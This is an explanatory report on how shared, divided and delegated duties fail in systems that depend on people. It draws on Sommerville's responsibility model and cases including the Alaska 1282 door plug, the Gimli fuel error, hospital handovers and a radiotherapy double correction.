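# How shared and delegated duties fail in systems that depend on people

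## What it means to share or delegate a duty in a system that relies on people

In hospitals, airlines, oil platforms and households, people divide duties among themselves, pass them to one another or hand them over to machines. A human-in-the-loop system depends on people's actions, approvals or checks, as well as on its machines, to work correctly. Such a system can fail even when nobody is careless and no component breaks, because one party has a reasonable but wrong idea of what another is doing.

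Blood tests in British general practice are an ordinary example. For *‘I guess I’ll wait to hear’*, Watson, Salisbury and colleagues (2022) interviewed 28 patients and 19 general practitioners (GPs), and could often compare a doctor's and a patient's accounts of the same test. One man's C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, came back at 114, far above normal. Someone at the practice had noted on the result that he should see a doctor if he still had symptoms. His GP was sure that he would ring: "I know he would call if he was deteriorating anyway." The patient told the interviewer, "I've never, ever asked for my test results." He assumed someone would tell him if anything was wrong. The doctors could not have checked which patients had rung, because the practices did not generally record those calls.

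### Duties, and who answers for them

Dobson, Sommerville and Dewsbury's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on dependable systems, treats a responsibility, or duty, as a relation between two roles. One role holds the duty, and the other, the authority, gives it and expects the holder to account for it. The holder must bring about, prevent or maintain some state of affairs, which can be as large as a firm's solvency or as small as whether a particular door is shut. The holder, called an agent, can be a person, a role such as ward nurse, an organisation or a piece of automation. Authority is the power to decide, to command others, or to judge whether the holder has met the duty.

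Responsibility can be causal or consequential. Causal responsibility is the duty to make something happen or prevent it, while consequential responsibility is being answerable for the outcome. *Models for Responsibility Assignment*, by the computer scientist Ian Sommerville, gives the example of a janitor who has to check every two hours that the doors are locked, while a security officer answers for the security of the whole building. Sometimes the person answerable is much further removed from the work, as when a government minister answers for a department's error without having known of it. Dobson and colleagues hold that an agent can delegate causal responsibility but still answers for the choice to delegate. Consequential responsibility cannot normally be delegated, although the parties can sometimes transfer it outright.

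Whoever judges the outcome needs evidence, and someone must have the causal duty of producing it. For a secure building, the evidence might be entry logs, damage reports and a list of doors found open. Blame depends on what the duty holder did. On Sommerville's account, a janitor who followed the procedure deserves no blame if the building is burgled anyway, and the blame may belong to whoever designed or approved the procedure.

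Sommerville holds that machines can have only causal responsibility, because "automated components cannot be blamed". *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) reaches much the same division from legal and moral philosophy. It treats AI systems as neither legal persons nor moral agents, so they can have tasks but no moral or legal duties. *What's my role?* (2024) applies this scheme to safety-critical systems, and in it an automated driving system has the task of driving for as long as it is switched on. Both papers use "causal responsibility" to mean simply being a cause of an event, whereas Sommerville's use of the phrase is closer to their "task".

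The rule that machines cannot be held responsible for outcomes is partly a legal choice, and defendants have tried to avoid it. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its website's chatbot had told a customer. The Canadian tribunal in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) took this as a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission", and held the airline responsible for everything on its site. According to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, a California statute, AB 316, has barred a similar argument since 1 January 2026: businesses cannot plead that the AI they built, modified or used caused the harm autonomously. CalMatters' *AB 316* (2025) notes that defendants keep their other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability.

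Some lawyers would instead give AI systems legal personality. Jason Allen and Florian Gamper reject this and argue that liability must in the end attach to natural or legal persons (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency*, 2026). Claudio Zucca objects that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could spread one business over many of them, each with little capital to pay for harm (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). Such entities would be legally liable for harm they couldn't pay for.

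### Joint, divided and delegated duties

Sommerville distinguishes three ways of sharing a duty, which differ in who draws the line between the parties.

Joint responsibility means that several agents hold a duty together and decide among themselves how to meet it. Three people who produce a newsletter, for example, decide who writes and who does the layout, and can change the arrangement later. Divided responsibility means that different agents hold the duty in different circumstances, under a rule set by an outside authority. A junior doctor on night duty prescribes for patients who get worse, but must call a more experienced doctor to take over cases beyond the junior's competence. The junior has to interpret this rule, and so has to judge the limits of their own competence. Delegated responsibility means that an agent passes on all or part of a duty but remains answerable for it. A university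 admissions officer, for example, lets a secretary decide on applicants with standard qualifications but takes back the unusual cases. The officer becomes the authority for the delegated part, and so needs a way to learn how the secretary is handling it.

The duty in the admissions example is also divided, since ordinary and unusual cases are handled separately. Sommerville notes that delegation often divides a duty this way.

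### How an assignment goes wrong

An assignment can be defective before anyone has acted on it. Sommerville lists six defects, which he calls responsibility vulnerabilities:

- Unassigned: no agent holds the duty. This is commonest where designers thought about what normally happens and not about exceptions.
- Duplicated: several agents each believe that they hold the duty, and each acts on it.
- Uncommunicated: a role carries the duty on paper, but nobody has told the person in the role.
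- Misassigned: the holder lacks the competence or the resources.
- Overloaded: the holder has more duties than anyone could meet at once, typically when an exception arrives on top of routine work.
- Fragile: there is one holder and no backup, which matters most when the duty cannot wait.

An unassigned or uncommunicated duty tends to produce a gap, a needed action that no party takes because each thinks it is not theirs or is already done. *Comprehensive analysis method of key risk factors in the subway operation accident* describes such a gap during a major subway flood. The operator activated its emergency plan, but it was unclear who commanded flood control on site, and the response was late and chaotic. Duplication produces an overlap, an action or decision that two or more parties each treat as their responsibility. Sommerville thinks an overlap is merely inefficient if the parties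 understand the duty in the same way, and harmful if they understand it differently. That is right when two people write the same report, but two people who understand a duty in the same way can still harm a patient if each gives the same dose of insulin.

Sommerville illustrates the point of such a list with an investment club. Alan, the treasurer, manages the cash and reports on it every month. Bob, the chairman, can also buy and sell shares, so that the club can always trade quickly. These assignments immediately raise the questions of who reports if Alan is away and how he and Bob coordinate their trades. The members may decide that they can live with the answers, but they will then have made that choice deliberately. This report later describes Sommerville's graphical notation for such assignments, along with the methods for finding gaps.

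The blood test fits the list less neatly. Each man thought the duty was the other's, so it was not quite unassigned. An analyst who lists who officially holds each duty will miss a case like this unless they also ask what each party believes.

Two further defects concern authority. The holder may have the duty but not the power to carry it out. Sommerville's example is a manager who must cut a department's costs while head office makes all the staffing decisions. The holder may also answer to one authority for the task and to another manager for everything else, when the two want different things.

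Sommerville and colleagues observed the second kind in a British hospital. A bed manager was answerable for finding every incoming patient a bed. An admissions secretary allocated the beds from a database, which ward nurses were meant to update whenever a patient left. The database was rarely accurate. Nurses put patients first and entered changes late or forgot them. They also withheld updates on purpose to keep a bed for someone, often a patient they knew, whose planned operation the hospital might otherwise cancel. The directorate manager had authority over bed allocation but could not order the nurses to stop, because they reported to the nursing director, in another branch of the hierarchy.

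It usually worked well enough. If the database showed six free beds and there were five or seven, nobody suffered. When it showed none, the bed manager, a former nurse who knew the practice, phoned or walked round the wards to look for empty beds. She did not think the inaccuracy was a problem, and even the administrators recognised that letting clinical judgement prevail was often the best balance.

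### Two premises that designs leave unstated

Dobson and colleagues write that designers who don't analyse such weaknesses too often end up with a system that rests on "optimistic assumptions" about how people perform their duties and how well they communicate. The first, the compliance assumption, is that people will follow the procedure or the machine's instructions. The second, the communication assumption, is that people or machines will report what they have done, seen or decided.

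A small invented case shows what each premise contributes. Two carers look after one patient, who needs one tablet in the evening. The procedure is to look at the chart and, if the box is empty, to give the tablet and tick the box. Let *g* be the number of tablets the first carer has given (0 or 1), and let *r* be 1 if the box has a tick and 0 if it is empty. The second carer sees only *r*, and gives 1 − *r* tablets. The patient's total is therefore

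*N* = *g* + (1 − *r*) = 1 + (*g* − *r*).

If the chart is accurate, *r* equals *g* and the patient gets one tablet. If the first carer gives the tablet but doesn't tick the box, *g* is 1, *r* is 0, and the patient gets two. If the first carer ticks the box in advance and then forgets the tablet, the patient gets none. In both cases the second carer has followed the procedure correctly, and the error equals the difference between what the first carer gave and what the chart shows.

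In that case, the communication assumption fails. The term 1 − *r* depends on the compliance assumption, which is that the second carer looks at the chart and follows it. If the second carer gives the tablet without looking, the patient gets a double dose whenever the first carer has already given it. If the second carer sees an empty box and does nothing, the patient misses the dose whenever the first carer has not given it. A failure of either assumption can therefore lead to a double dose or a missed one.

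Safety researchers have standard names for the results. *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior* (Bolton, 2017) sets out Erik Hollnagel's classification of errors by how the observable action departs from the plan. An omission is a failure to perform an action, and a repetition is performing the last action again. If other steps came in between, the strict term is a jump backward, but for shared duties "repetition" can cover both. The classification deliberately leaves out causes, for which Bolton turns to James Reason's work on lapses of attention and mistaken plans. Separating the form of an error from its cause is useful for shared duties because the person who repeats an action may have had no lapse at all. In the carers' case, the second carer did nothing wrong when that evening is viewed alone, and the error appears only when both carers' actions are viewed as one sequence.

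Accidental double doses are a common medication error. They made up 28.2% of the medication errors that American poison centres recorded in 2013, according to the *2013 Annual Report of the American Association of Poison Control Centers*. *Therapeutic errors involving diabetes medications reported to United States poison centers* gives a share of 29.1%, or 45,824 cases, for diabetes medicines between 2000 and 2021. These figures do not separate doses repeated by one forgetful person from those given by two uncoordinated carers, so they cannot show how many of the errors came from sharing the duty.

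Silence is an unreliable record of whether someone has carried out a duty. Gynaecologists in Flanders often work on the principle that no news is good news, according to *Untimely follow-up after cervical cancer screening*. The patient hears nothing if her smear is normal, but also if the result is still pending, the doctor has overlooked it, or the practice has an old address for her.

Designers, and sometimes their lawyers, rely on compliance in the same way. The security writer Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for its AI search summaries, rejecting the defence that "users can check for themselves". That defence depended on a check that users might not make.

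### When the parties belong to different organisations

These problems are worse when a duty crosses an organisational boundary. Dobson and colleagues attribute this to differences in how organisations interpret a duty, what they prioritise, how competent they are and what their policies allow. Sommerville observes that the contract that should settle these differences is often too loosely defined to do so, and may be entirely implicit, which leaves the parties to establish in court, after a failure, what they had agreed.

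In *The influence of interorganizational factors on offshore incidents*, Milch and Laumann started with 50 official investigation reports on incidents in the Norwegian oil industry from 2006 to 2016, and analysed the 22 in which problems between companies had contributed to the incident. Roles and responsibilities were unclear in 12 of the 22, and communication between companies broke down in 16. Because the reports were selected for these problems, the counts show what goes wrong between companies but not how often it causes accidents.

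In one lifting incident, the operator and its supplier had not specified in their contract who would ensure that the equipment met safety requirements. Nobody found its faults when the operator ordered it or when the supplier shipped it. After a serious gas or oil leak on another installation, investigators asked who should have checked that the final design of the valves was robust. People kept referring them to other disciplines, units or companies. In cases like these, Milch and Laumann repeatedly found that each party assumed another was taking care of safety, so nobody did tasks such as risk analysis.

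The hospital's nurse and admissions secretary had different managers, but one person above them both could have settled a dispute. When two companies share a duty, no one person has authority over both. On one drill floor, a contractor had been hired to do work that was in practice split between its own staff and the drilling company's, and it was unclear who was responsible and who had authority.

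The same distinction applies to records. In one of the Norwegian cases, a manufacturer's new certificates came with drawings of the original design, although the equipment had since been modified. *Closing the loop on test results to reduce communication failures* reports that clinicians disagreed about whether the doctor who ordered a test, the radiologist or the patient's primary care provider had to follow it up. They were also unsure when the duty ended, and whether an emergency doctor who had sent the result on to primary care had done enough.

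The problem is acute in ports, where port authorities, terminal operators, customs and shipping lines all work on the same ships. In *A Systems‐Based Approach for Analyzing Interorganizational Coordination Within Port Risk Control Structures*, Meléndez and Goerlandt (2026) draw on 233 coordination problems they had identified in 50 publications about ports and comparable high-risk sectors. Flawed roles and authority, disrupted messages, and broken feedback are separate categories. The figure of 233 reflects how much researchers have written about the subject, not how often ports fail.

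The boundary between companies is only part of the problem. Several of the Norwegian reports found the same confusion among units of the largest operator, and Milch and Laumann conclude that the industry may simply tend to start work before making clear who does what. Within a single company, though, there is at least a manager senior enough to fix this.

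## How an action is skipped when work is split or handed over

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. One flight attendant and seven passengers had minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely. The panel was a door plug, about 29 inches wide and 59 high, which fills the opening for an exit door the airline doesn't need. Four bolts stop the plug from sliding upwards off the fittings that hold it in place.

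According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), Boeing staff removed the plug's bolts at the factory so that another company could repair some rivets, and nobody put them back. The bolts were still missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft about three months before the accident. The plug then crept upwards by fractions of an inch on successive flights until it came free.

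### Two companies and one repair

Spirit AeroSystems, which builds 737 fuselages, had installed the plug with all its bolts before shipping the fuselage to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. On 1 September 2023, the day after it arrived, Boeing's staff found five faulty rivets in the frame next to the plug. One of Spirit's suppliers had put them in, so the repair was Spirit's job, and Spirit kept its own mechanics and inspectors at Renton for such work. But the mechanics couldn't replace the rivets with the plug closed, and Boeing's rules didn't let them remove anything already installed. So Boeing had to open the plug, Spirit had to replace the rivets, and Boeing had to close the plug and inspect the result.

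The two companies argued over the rivets for more than a week. On 6 September, a Spirit mechanic and a Spirit inspector recorded that the new rivets were in. The same day, Boeing's inspectors found the old rivets still there, under fresh paint. Spirit later said the mechanic had confused the aircraft with another one. Spirit then declared the damage acceptable, but Boeing rejected that, and its staff twice escalated the problem to more senior managers.

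Under Boeing's procedure for undoing finished work, whoever takes a part off normally files a removal record in the production system. The record cancels the earlier approval, lists the steps for putting the part back, shows who must sign for each step, and requires a final inspection. At least some of the people involved knew the procedure might apply here. On the evening of 17 September, someone noted in the job's message log that "a removal needs to [be] written first" if anything had to come off.

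Somebody opened the plug the next morning without filing one. The NTSB never learned who. The door team's most experienced member, who usually opened plugs, was on leave that day and the next. Investigators interviewed four of his colleagues, who each had less than two years' experience on 737 doors and had never opened a plug. One, a team lead, recalled telling the door manager that he did not have the special tools that a plug, unlike a door, needed.

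The plug was still open just after five in the afternoon on 19 September. By 6.39 that evening it was shut, although Boeing allowed only the door team to close a plug and nobody from that team was at work. A photograph from that time, which Boeing employees sent one another while discussing how to restore the cabin interior, shows empty holes in the three visible bolt positions. The next day, when wall panels already covered the plug, an inspector gave final approval to the job that had turned up the rivet fault. She told investigators that she had checked that every step of the rivet repair was signed but had not looked at the aircraft.

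### Why a missing record looks like no work

Boeing's production system had a record of the rivet fault from the first day, and the job it belonged to could not close until somebody cleared it. While nobody acted, the fault stayed on the list and managers kept hearing about it. But the bolts would have appeared on a list only if the person who removed them had entered them. Without that entry, the system still showed a plug that Spirit had installed and inspectors had approved, as if no one had touched it since.

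An inspector should check the plug whenever someone has opened it, but sees only whether there is a removal record. If there is no record, someone may or may not have opened the plug, and the paperwork is the same in both cases.

An unticked box on the two carers' medicine chart was just as ambiguous, but it led to a double dose because the second carer responded by giving the tablet. At Renton, people normally did nothing when a record was absent, so a missing entry led to a skipped inspection.

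More careful inspection does little about this. Suppose that a fraction *p* of openings go unrecorded. Let *a* be the chance that someone closes the plug wrongly when there is a record to follow, *b* the chance of the same mistake without one, and *m* the chance that an inspector misses it. The chance that an opened plug leaves the factory badly closed is then

*P* = (1 − *p*) × *a* × *m* + *p* × *b*.

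The last term does not contain *m*, because no inspector comes. If, for illustration, *p* is 2%, *a* is 5%, *b* is 50% and *m* is 10%, then *P* is about 1.5%. An inspector who misses nothing would reduce *P* to 1%, and halving the number of unrecorded openings would have about the same effect. Setting *b* much higher than *a* is reasonable because the removal record also contains the instructions for closing the plug, and the NTSB concluded that the absence of the record made an improper closure more likely.

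Boeing's records are weak evidence about the true value of *p*. They show 62 earlier occasions since 2018 on which staff opened or removed a plug, on 28 aircraft, and every one has a removal record. But Boeing found those cases by searching its records, so it would have missed any opening that nobody recorded. The aircraft themselves provide better evidence. After the accident, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, grounded 171 aircraft of the same type until airlines had checked their plugs. The bolts were in place on every aircraft the airlines inspected, so missing bolts were rare. Nobody knows how often staff opened a plug, filed nothing and put the bolts back correctly.

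Boeing had plenty of warning that people did not always file the record when they removed other parts. The instruction on removals ran to more than 50 pages and said more about when a record was unnecessary than about when to file one. Boeing had revised it substantially 11 times in ten years. Between 2018 and 2023, Boeing or the FAA raised 16 compliance problems involving the instruction, and internal audits across Boeing's production lines kept finding unauthorised removals. Yet in the year to September 2023, FAA inspectors listed 68 alleged violations at Renton without mentioning the instruction.

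Boeing had one other chance to notice the missing bolts. When staff set the original job aside to wait for the rivets, they should have marked each of its steps to be repeated around the plug. Someone would then have inspected that area again for faults such as open holes. Instead, staff marked the job in a way that left the remaining work unclear, and someone gave the final signature without a second inspection. The NTSB thinks that correct marking might have exposed the missing bolts. The rivet fault alone would have triggered the second inspection, even without a removal record.

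### A task without an owner

The rules at Renton specified who should open and close the plug, but when Air Canada Flight 143 ran out of fuel on 23 July 1983, nobody at the airline could say with confidence whose job it had been to calculate how much fuel was on board. The aircraft, a nearly new Boeing 767, was flying from Ottawa to Edmonton. Its captain glided it to a disused air base at Gimli, Manitoba, and all 69 people aboard survived, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 767-233 C-GAUN, Saturday 23 July 1983*.

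The Canadian government appointed a judge, Lockwood, to investigate. His instructions, recorded in his *Final Report of the Board of Inquiry* (1985), included examining how Air Canada divided the work of servicing, maintaining and operating its aircraft, and that division proved important.

According to the Board of Inquiry's *The Factual Circumstances of the Accident* (1985), the aircraft's fuel gauges were blank in Montreal before the flight, so ground staff used measuring sticks to find the depth of fuel in the tanks. Someone then had to convert centimetres to litres, using a printed table, and litres to kilograms by hand. A litre of fuel weighs about 0.8 kilograms, or 1.77 pounds. The rest of Air Canada's fleet worked in pounds, and the fueller supplied the figure 1.77. The board reconstructed the arithmetic as follows.

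| Step | As done in Montreal | Done correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel already on board | 7,682 litres × 1.77 = 13,597, taken for kilograms | 7,682 × 1.77 ÷ 2.2 = 6,180 kg |
| Fuel to add, to reach 22,300 kg | 22,300 − 13,597 = 8,703 | 22,300 − 6,180 = 16,120 kg |
| Litres to pump | 8,703 ÷ 1.77 = 4,916 | 16,120 ÷ 1.77 × 2.2 = 20,036 |

The fueller rounded the answer up to 5,000 litres, a quarter of what the aircraft needed. The skipped action was the conversion between pounds and kilograms, at 2.2 pounds to the kilogram.

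On Air Canada's older aircraft of this size, a third crew member, called the second officer or flight engineer, kept the fuel log and did the conversions whenever staff had to measure the fuel by hand. The 767 had computers that did most of that officer's work, and the airline flew it with two pilots. Nobody needed to do the conversions while the gauges worked, but Air Canada had abolished the post without deciding who would do them when the computers failed.

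The board found that the chief flying instructor for the 767 and the engineer in charge of its operating manual had agreed to copy the fuel procedures of the DC-9, an older aircraft that also had two pilots. But when a DC-9 had a broken gauge, ground staff normally filled its tanks to the top and measured only to confirm that they were full. This procedure seldom required anyone to calculate the fuel, so copying it could not settle who should do so. Air Canada's lawyer argued that the instructor thought the agreement meant pilots would not calculate the fuel, while the engineer thought it meant maintenance would not. The board found the claim about the engineer hard to reconcile with his own evidence, but agreed that the two men had drawn different conclusions.

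At the hearings, senior pilots said that the calculation belonged to maintenance. The senior director of maintenance denied this but, when asked whose job it was, replied, "my answer is I don't know." Every other airline the board heard from gave the task to maintenance, and the board thought one could reasonably read the manuals as doing the same. But nobody in Air Canada's maintenance department had read them that way, and nobody had trained for the task. On Sommerville's list of defects, then, the duty was either unassigned or uncommunicated, with the same result that day.

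In Montreal, two technicians and both pilots worked on the fuel calculation rather than standing back. "We agreed that we are going to do the - our best," one technician testified. The other suspected that the result had to be roughly halved to give kilograms, but he ran out of paper and left the sum to his colleagues. The first stopped his own calculation when he saw the fueller and a colleague leave the cockpit as if they knew the answer. The captain checked the multiplication and rightly found it correct. The second technician's suspicion was roughly right, but nobody had the specific job of following it up.

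In Ottawa a different ground crew measured the fuel again, and the captain used almost the same conversion factor. The result matched what he expected, so no one questioned it. Yet that morning in Edmonton, a fueller and another Air Canada captain had converted between litres and kilograms on the same aircraft without difficulty. The fueller did this conversion regularly to know how much fuel he had left in his truck.

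The lack of an owner was only one cause, and perhaps not the main one. The airline's rules forbade a 767 to leave with all its fuel gauges blank, whatever the measuring sticks showed. The captain knew the rule, but a handover had led him to believe that someone had authorised an exception.

### Passing on a duty and what goes with it

A technician in Edmonton had found that he could restore the aircraft's fuel gauges by switching off one faulty channel of the processor behind them, and had taped the circuit breaker to show this. The gauges then worked throughout the flight to Montreal. There, the captain talked to his successor for a few minutes near the car park, partly about a problem with the fuel system. The new captain came away believing that the aircraft had been flying without gauges for at least a day.

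Meanwhile one of the Montreal technicians had switched the faulty channel back on for a test, which blanked the gauges. The fueller's arrival distracted him and he forgot to switch it off again. The new captain then entered the cockpit and saw the blank gauges he was expecting. The logbook entries also seemed to fit, and nobody told him that this fault was new.

If he had repeated back to his colleague what he had understood, that the aircraft had come from Edmonton without fuel gauges, the colleague could have corrected him at once. Hospitals have tried to make this kind of reply routine. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* describes a handover as the transfer of both information and accountability. It also notes that a doctor starting a night shift takes on more patients than usual, most of them unfamiliar, with less supervision.

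I-PASS is a widely used format for these conversations. *Improving Patient Handoffs and Transitions in Care Among Residents* explains that I stands for illness severity, P for a summary of the patient's case, and A for a list of things to do. The first S covers awareness of the situation and plans for what might go wrong, and the second is a synthesis by the receiver. In this last step, the incoming doctor restates the important points and what needs doing, which gives the outgoing doctor evidence of what the incoming doctor understood.

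Amy Starmer and colleagues published the main trial of I-PASS in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2014. They compared error rates before and after nine training programmes for hospital doctors in the United States and Canada adopted I-PASS on their children's wards. According to *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*, medical errors fell by 23% and preventable adverse events (avoidable harm from care) fell by 30%. *Adapting the I-PASS Handoff Program for Emergency Department Inter-Shift Handoffs* gives starting rates of 24 errors and four preventable adverse events per 100 admissions, but puts the fall in errors at 26%. On either figure, there were about six fewer errors and one fewer preventable adverse event per 100 admissions.

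That is a large effect for a change in how people talk, but the trial had no parallel control group of hospitals, so some of the improvement may have had other causes. The programmes also introduced I-PASS together with training and an electronic handover tool. The result supports the whole package, but we can't tell from it how much of the benefit came from the receiver's restatement.

Later work has had more success in improving handovers than in showing that patients benefit. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 electronic handovers between orthopaedic surgeons. Eight of nine handover elements were better 18 months after the I-PASS intervention, but rates of readmission and of complications such as urinary infection did not differ significantly. Those outcomes have many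 causes besides poor handovers, so they are an imprecise measure of the intervention's effect. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit* reports gains in every element at a Sudanese teaching hospital, despite shortages of supplies and poor data systems.

*Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* identifies continued compliance as the most evident weakness of I-PASS. It cites a 2016 study in which a structured electronic tool raised trainees' compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* considers the benefits of I-PASS clear for doctors in training but still uncertain for more experienced ones.

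### Notices that reached nobody who would act

Much of the work that passes between clinicians now goes through software. Unlike a conversation, software doesn't put the two people in the same place, and the sender may never find out whether the work arrived.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans. At its medical centre in Houston, every positive stool test for hidden blood, a possible sign of bowel cancer, was supposed to trigger an electronic notice to the patient's doctor. Staff found that 40% of the notices had no recorded response after two weeks, although all the patients were eligible for a colonoscopy. In *Improving follow-up of abnormal cancer screens using electronic health records*, Singh, Wilson and colleagues (2009) interviewed 11 people and tracked 490 notices to find out why.

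Patients collected their samples on cards, and many never sent them back, so staff entered an order for the test only once a card had reached the laboratory. Unless the doctor's name was on the card, the technicians could not easily tell who had asked for the test, so they entered a member of the laboratory staff as the person ordering it. They expected the software to copy the result to the patient's primary care doctor, but a wrong setting prevented it.

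For more than a third of positive results, the only notice went to someone in the laboratory who did not know that the doctor had not received one. The doctors had no reason to suspect a problem either, because to them a lost notice looked the same as a card that the patient had never returned.

Before the repair, 29.9% of the results that went only to the laboratory had no response within 30 days, compared with 4.5% of the others. In November 2008 the hospital added code that linked each patient to a primary care doctor. The rate for laboratory-only results immediately fell to 5.4% and stayed low for the next four months. The rate for the other results rose slightly, to 6.6%, so it is unlikely that doctors had simply become more diligent. The study covered one hospital, and none of its patients had a delayed cancer diagnosis, but it is unusually good evidence that one faulty setting caused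 most of the missed follow-up on laboratory-only results. Nobody could establish when the setting had gone wrong.

Delivering information correctly does not help if the recipient has left. VA hospitals use structured investigations called root-cause analyses to establish what went wrong and why. In *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, Powell, Sittig and colleagues (2020) reviewed the analyses of outpatient delays from 2013 to mid-2018 and found 88 in which a diagnosis was late and information technology was involved. The median delay was six months among the cases where they could calculate it.

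In 18 of the 88 cases, cover for absent staff was inadequate. One clinician's biopsy results arrived while she was on maternity leave, and nobody else received them. Imaging results went to a trainee who had finished a rotation and left. Each of these duties had one holder and no backup, an arrangement Sommerville calls fragile. In 11 cases, some of which may be among those 18, it was unclear who should follow up. A dermatologist consulted electronically advised that a patient should come to the skin clinic, but neither the dermatologist nor the primary care doctor made the referral. In one case, two clinicians received the biopsy results and neither acted on them. Because hospitals investigate only some of their delays, these counts can't show how common each problem is.

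One doctor in the same collection had chosen to be notified only of abnormal results. The laboratory system had no cut-off for one of the tests, so it did not flag an abnormal result, and the doctor never saw it. The setting was sensible for someone with a crowded inbox, but the lack of a notice could mean either that a result was normal or that the software had failed to flag an abnormal one.

### Remedies and their costs

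These cases support three remedies: giving each duty a named owner, having the receiver acknowledge every transfer, and raising an alarm when an expected action does not happen. Each has drawbacks, and none would have been enough in every case.

After the Gimli accident, Air Canada gave the fuel calculation to both the pilots and the maintenance staff. Each group had to work out the weight independently and then compare results, as the Board of Inquiry's *Recommendations With Respect to Aviation Safety* (1985) describes. New charts converted centimetres directly to kilograms, which removed the step that had gone wrong. The airline had to prepare both groups for a task that each might rarely face.

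It is hard to make trained people responsible for a task that is rarely done. Since the door plug accident, Boeing has required each new member of the door team to watch a set of tasks, do them with help, and then do them under supervision ten times. But between the start of 2022 and the accident aircraft's time at Renton, staff there recorded opening plugs on only six aircraft. If the set includes opening a plug, a trainee could wait years for enough real openings, so Boeing would have to stage some for practice.

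Whoever is responsible for a task also needs a deputy who can do it when they are away. Boeing had already reserved door plugs for one team, but the only member who knew how to open them was on leave. Providing cover can move the problem to the deputy. Powell and colleagues report that a VA clinician covering for coworkers received more than 200 notices in one day and missed an abnormal result. A rule about who may do a job does not stop others from doing it. Boeing now lets only staff with extra training start a removal record. That should improve the records, but it might also make missing records more likely if a plug is in the way and nobody on the shift is qualified to start one.

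Acknowledgement takes time on both sides at every handover, including the great majority in which nothing was wrong. It helps only if it means that the receiver has accepted the duty. One VA clinician received a note asking for a correction to an order, signed the note, and did not correct the order. In Houston, the laboratory employee could have acknowledged every stool-test result without bringing any patient closer to a colonoscopy. Acknowledgement also cannot help when no one begins a handover. As far as anyone knows, whoever closed the plug at Renton had received no instructions to confirm.

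An alarm that goes off when no response is recorded can catch that case, provided that it doesn't depend on the forgetful person's own report. For stool tests, the laboratory's positive result can start a clock, and a patient with no recorded response after 30 days goes on a list. The workload need not be heavy. Singh and colleagues reported more than 800 positive results a year at their hospital, and after the repair about 6% of them still had no response at 30 days, which is roughly 50 names a year, or one a week. Before the repair, the list would have grown by about two names a week, enough for someone to notice that most of them had come through the laboratory's workaround.

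Someone still has to work through the list of patients whose results seem to have been missed. In five of the VA's 88 cases, the diagnosis was late even though the hospital had a system for tracking high-risk results. Sending the alarm to the doctor who missed the first notice is a poor idea if that doctor already receives a hundred notices a day. Some patients will also be on the list by mistake, such as those whose doctors acted but did not record it.

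Boeing and Spirit have designed physical safeguards for the door plug that don't depend on anyone filing a record. Lanyards will keep removed bolts hanging in plain view beside their holes. Two additional devices will hold the plug down even without the bolts, and workers will not be able to fit the cabin wall panels until those devices are engaged. The new design requires the regulator's approval and modifications to aircraft already in service. In May 2025, 16 months after the accident, the companies were still preparing for certification, and Boeing expected to begin fitting the parts to new aircraft in 2026.

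## How an action is done twice

Between 1982 and 1991, the North Staffordshire Royal Infirmary in Stoke-on-Trent gave about a thousand cancer patients less radiation than their doctors had prescribed. The hospital's planning computer corrected treatments for the distance between the radiation source and the patient's skin, and the staff then made the same correction by hand.

According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report *Accident prevention through treatment planning*, until 1982 the staff calculated doses manually and usually placed the source 100 cm from the skin. For any other distance, the technologists applied a correction factor, following an unwritten rule. They rarely gave isocentric treatment, in which the machine rotates around the patient, because the calculations were cumbersome.

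The hospital acquired the computer in 1981 and began using it for patients in autumn 1982. Isocentric treatment then became more common, partly because the software made it easier to plan. When the first isocentric plan was ready, the technologists assumed that they still had to apply the factor, and a hospital physicist approved this. None of them realised that the software had already applied it.

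When computers replaced Air Canada's flight engineers, one of the engineers' calculations was no longer anyone's job. In Stoke, a computer took over a calculation, but nobody told the staff to stop doing it. Sommerville would call this a duplicated duty, though nobody had decided to assign it to both. Because the old rule was unwritten, nobody had a document to compare with the software's instructions.

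### The effect of the second correction

Radiation spreads out as it leaves its source, so its intensity falls with the square of the distance. At 90 cm the beam is (100/90)² ≈ 1.23 times as strong as at 100 cm, so the machine needs to run for only (90/100)² = 0.81 of the usual time. If the right time at 100 cm is 100 seconds, the right time at 90 cm is 81 seconds.

The software had already allowed for this. A technologist who then multiplied the 81 seconds by 0.81 would get about 66 seconds, and the patient would receive

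66 ÷ 81 ≈ 0.81

of the prescribed dose, a deficit of 19%. More generally, at a distance of *d* centimetres the patient received (*d*/100)² of the prescription. At 110 cm the same mistake would have caused an overdose of 21%. But when a machine rotates around a point 100 cm from its source and inside the patient, the skin is always nearer than 100 cm, so the second correction always reduces the dose.

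The IAEA gives the range of deficits as 5% to 35%, while Public Health England's *Radiotherapy error and near miss reporting* gives 5% to 30%. By the formula above, a 5% deficit corresponds to a distance of about 97.5 cm and a 35% deficit to about 81 cm. Many of the patients had isocentric treatment for only part of their course, which would have reduced their total deficit.

The final count was 1,045 patients. In 492 of them the cancer returned at the treated site, and the IAEA says these recurrences could be attributed to the error. Some tumours return even after a full dose, so the error probably caused fewer than 492.

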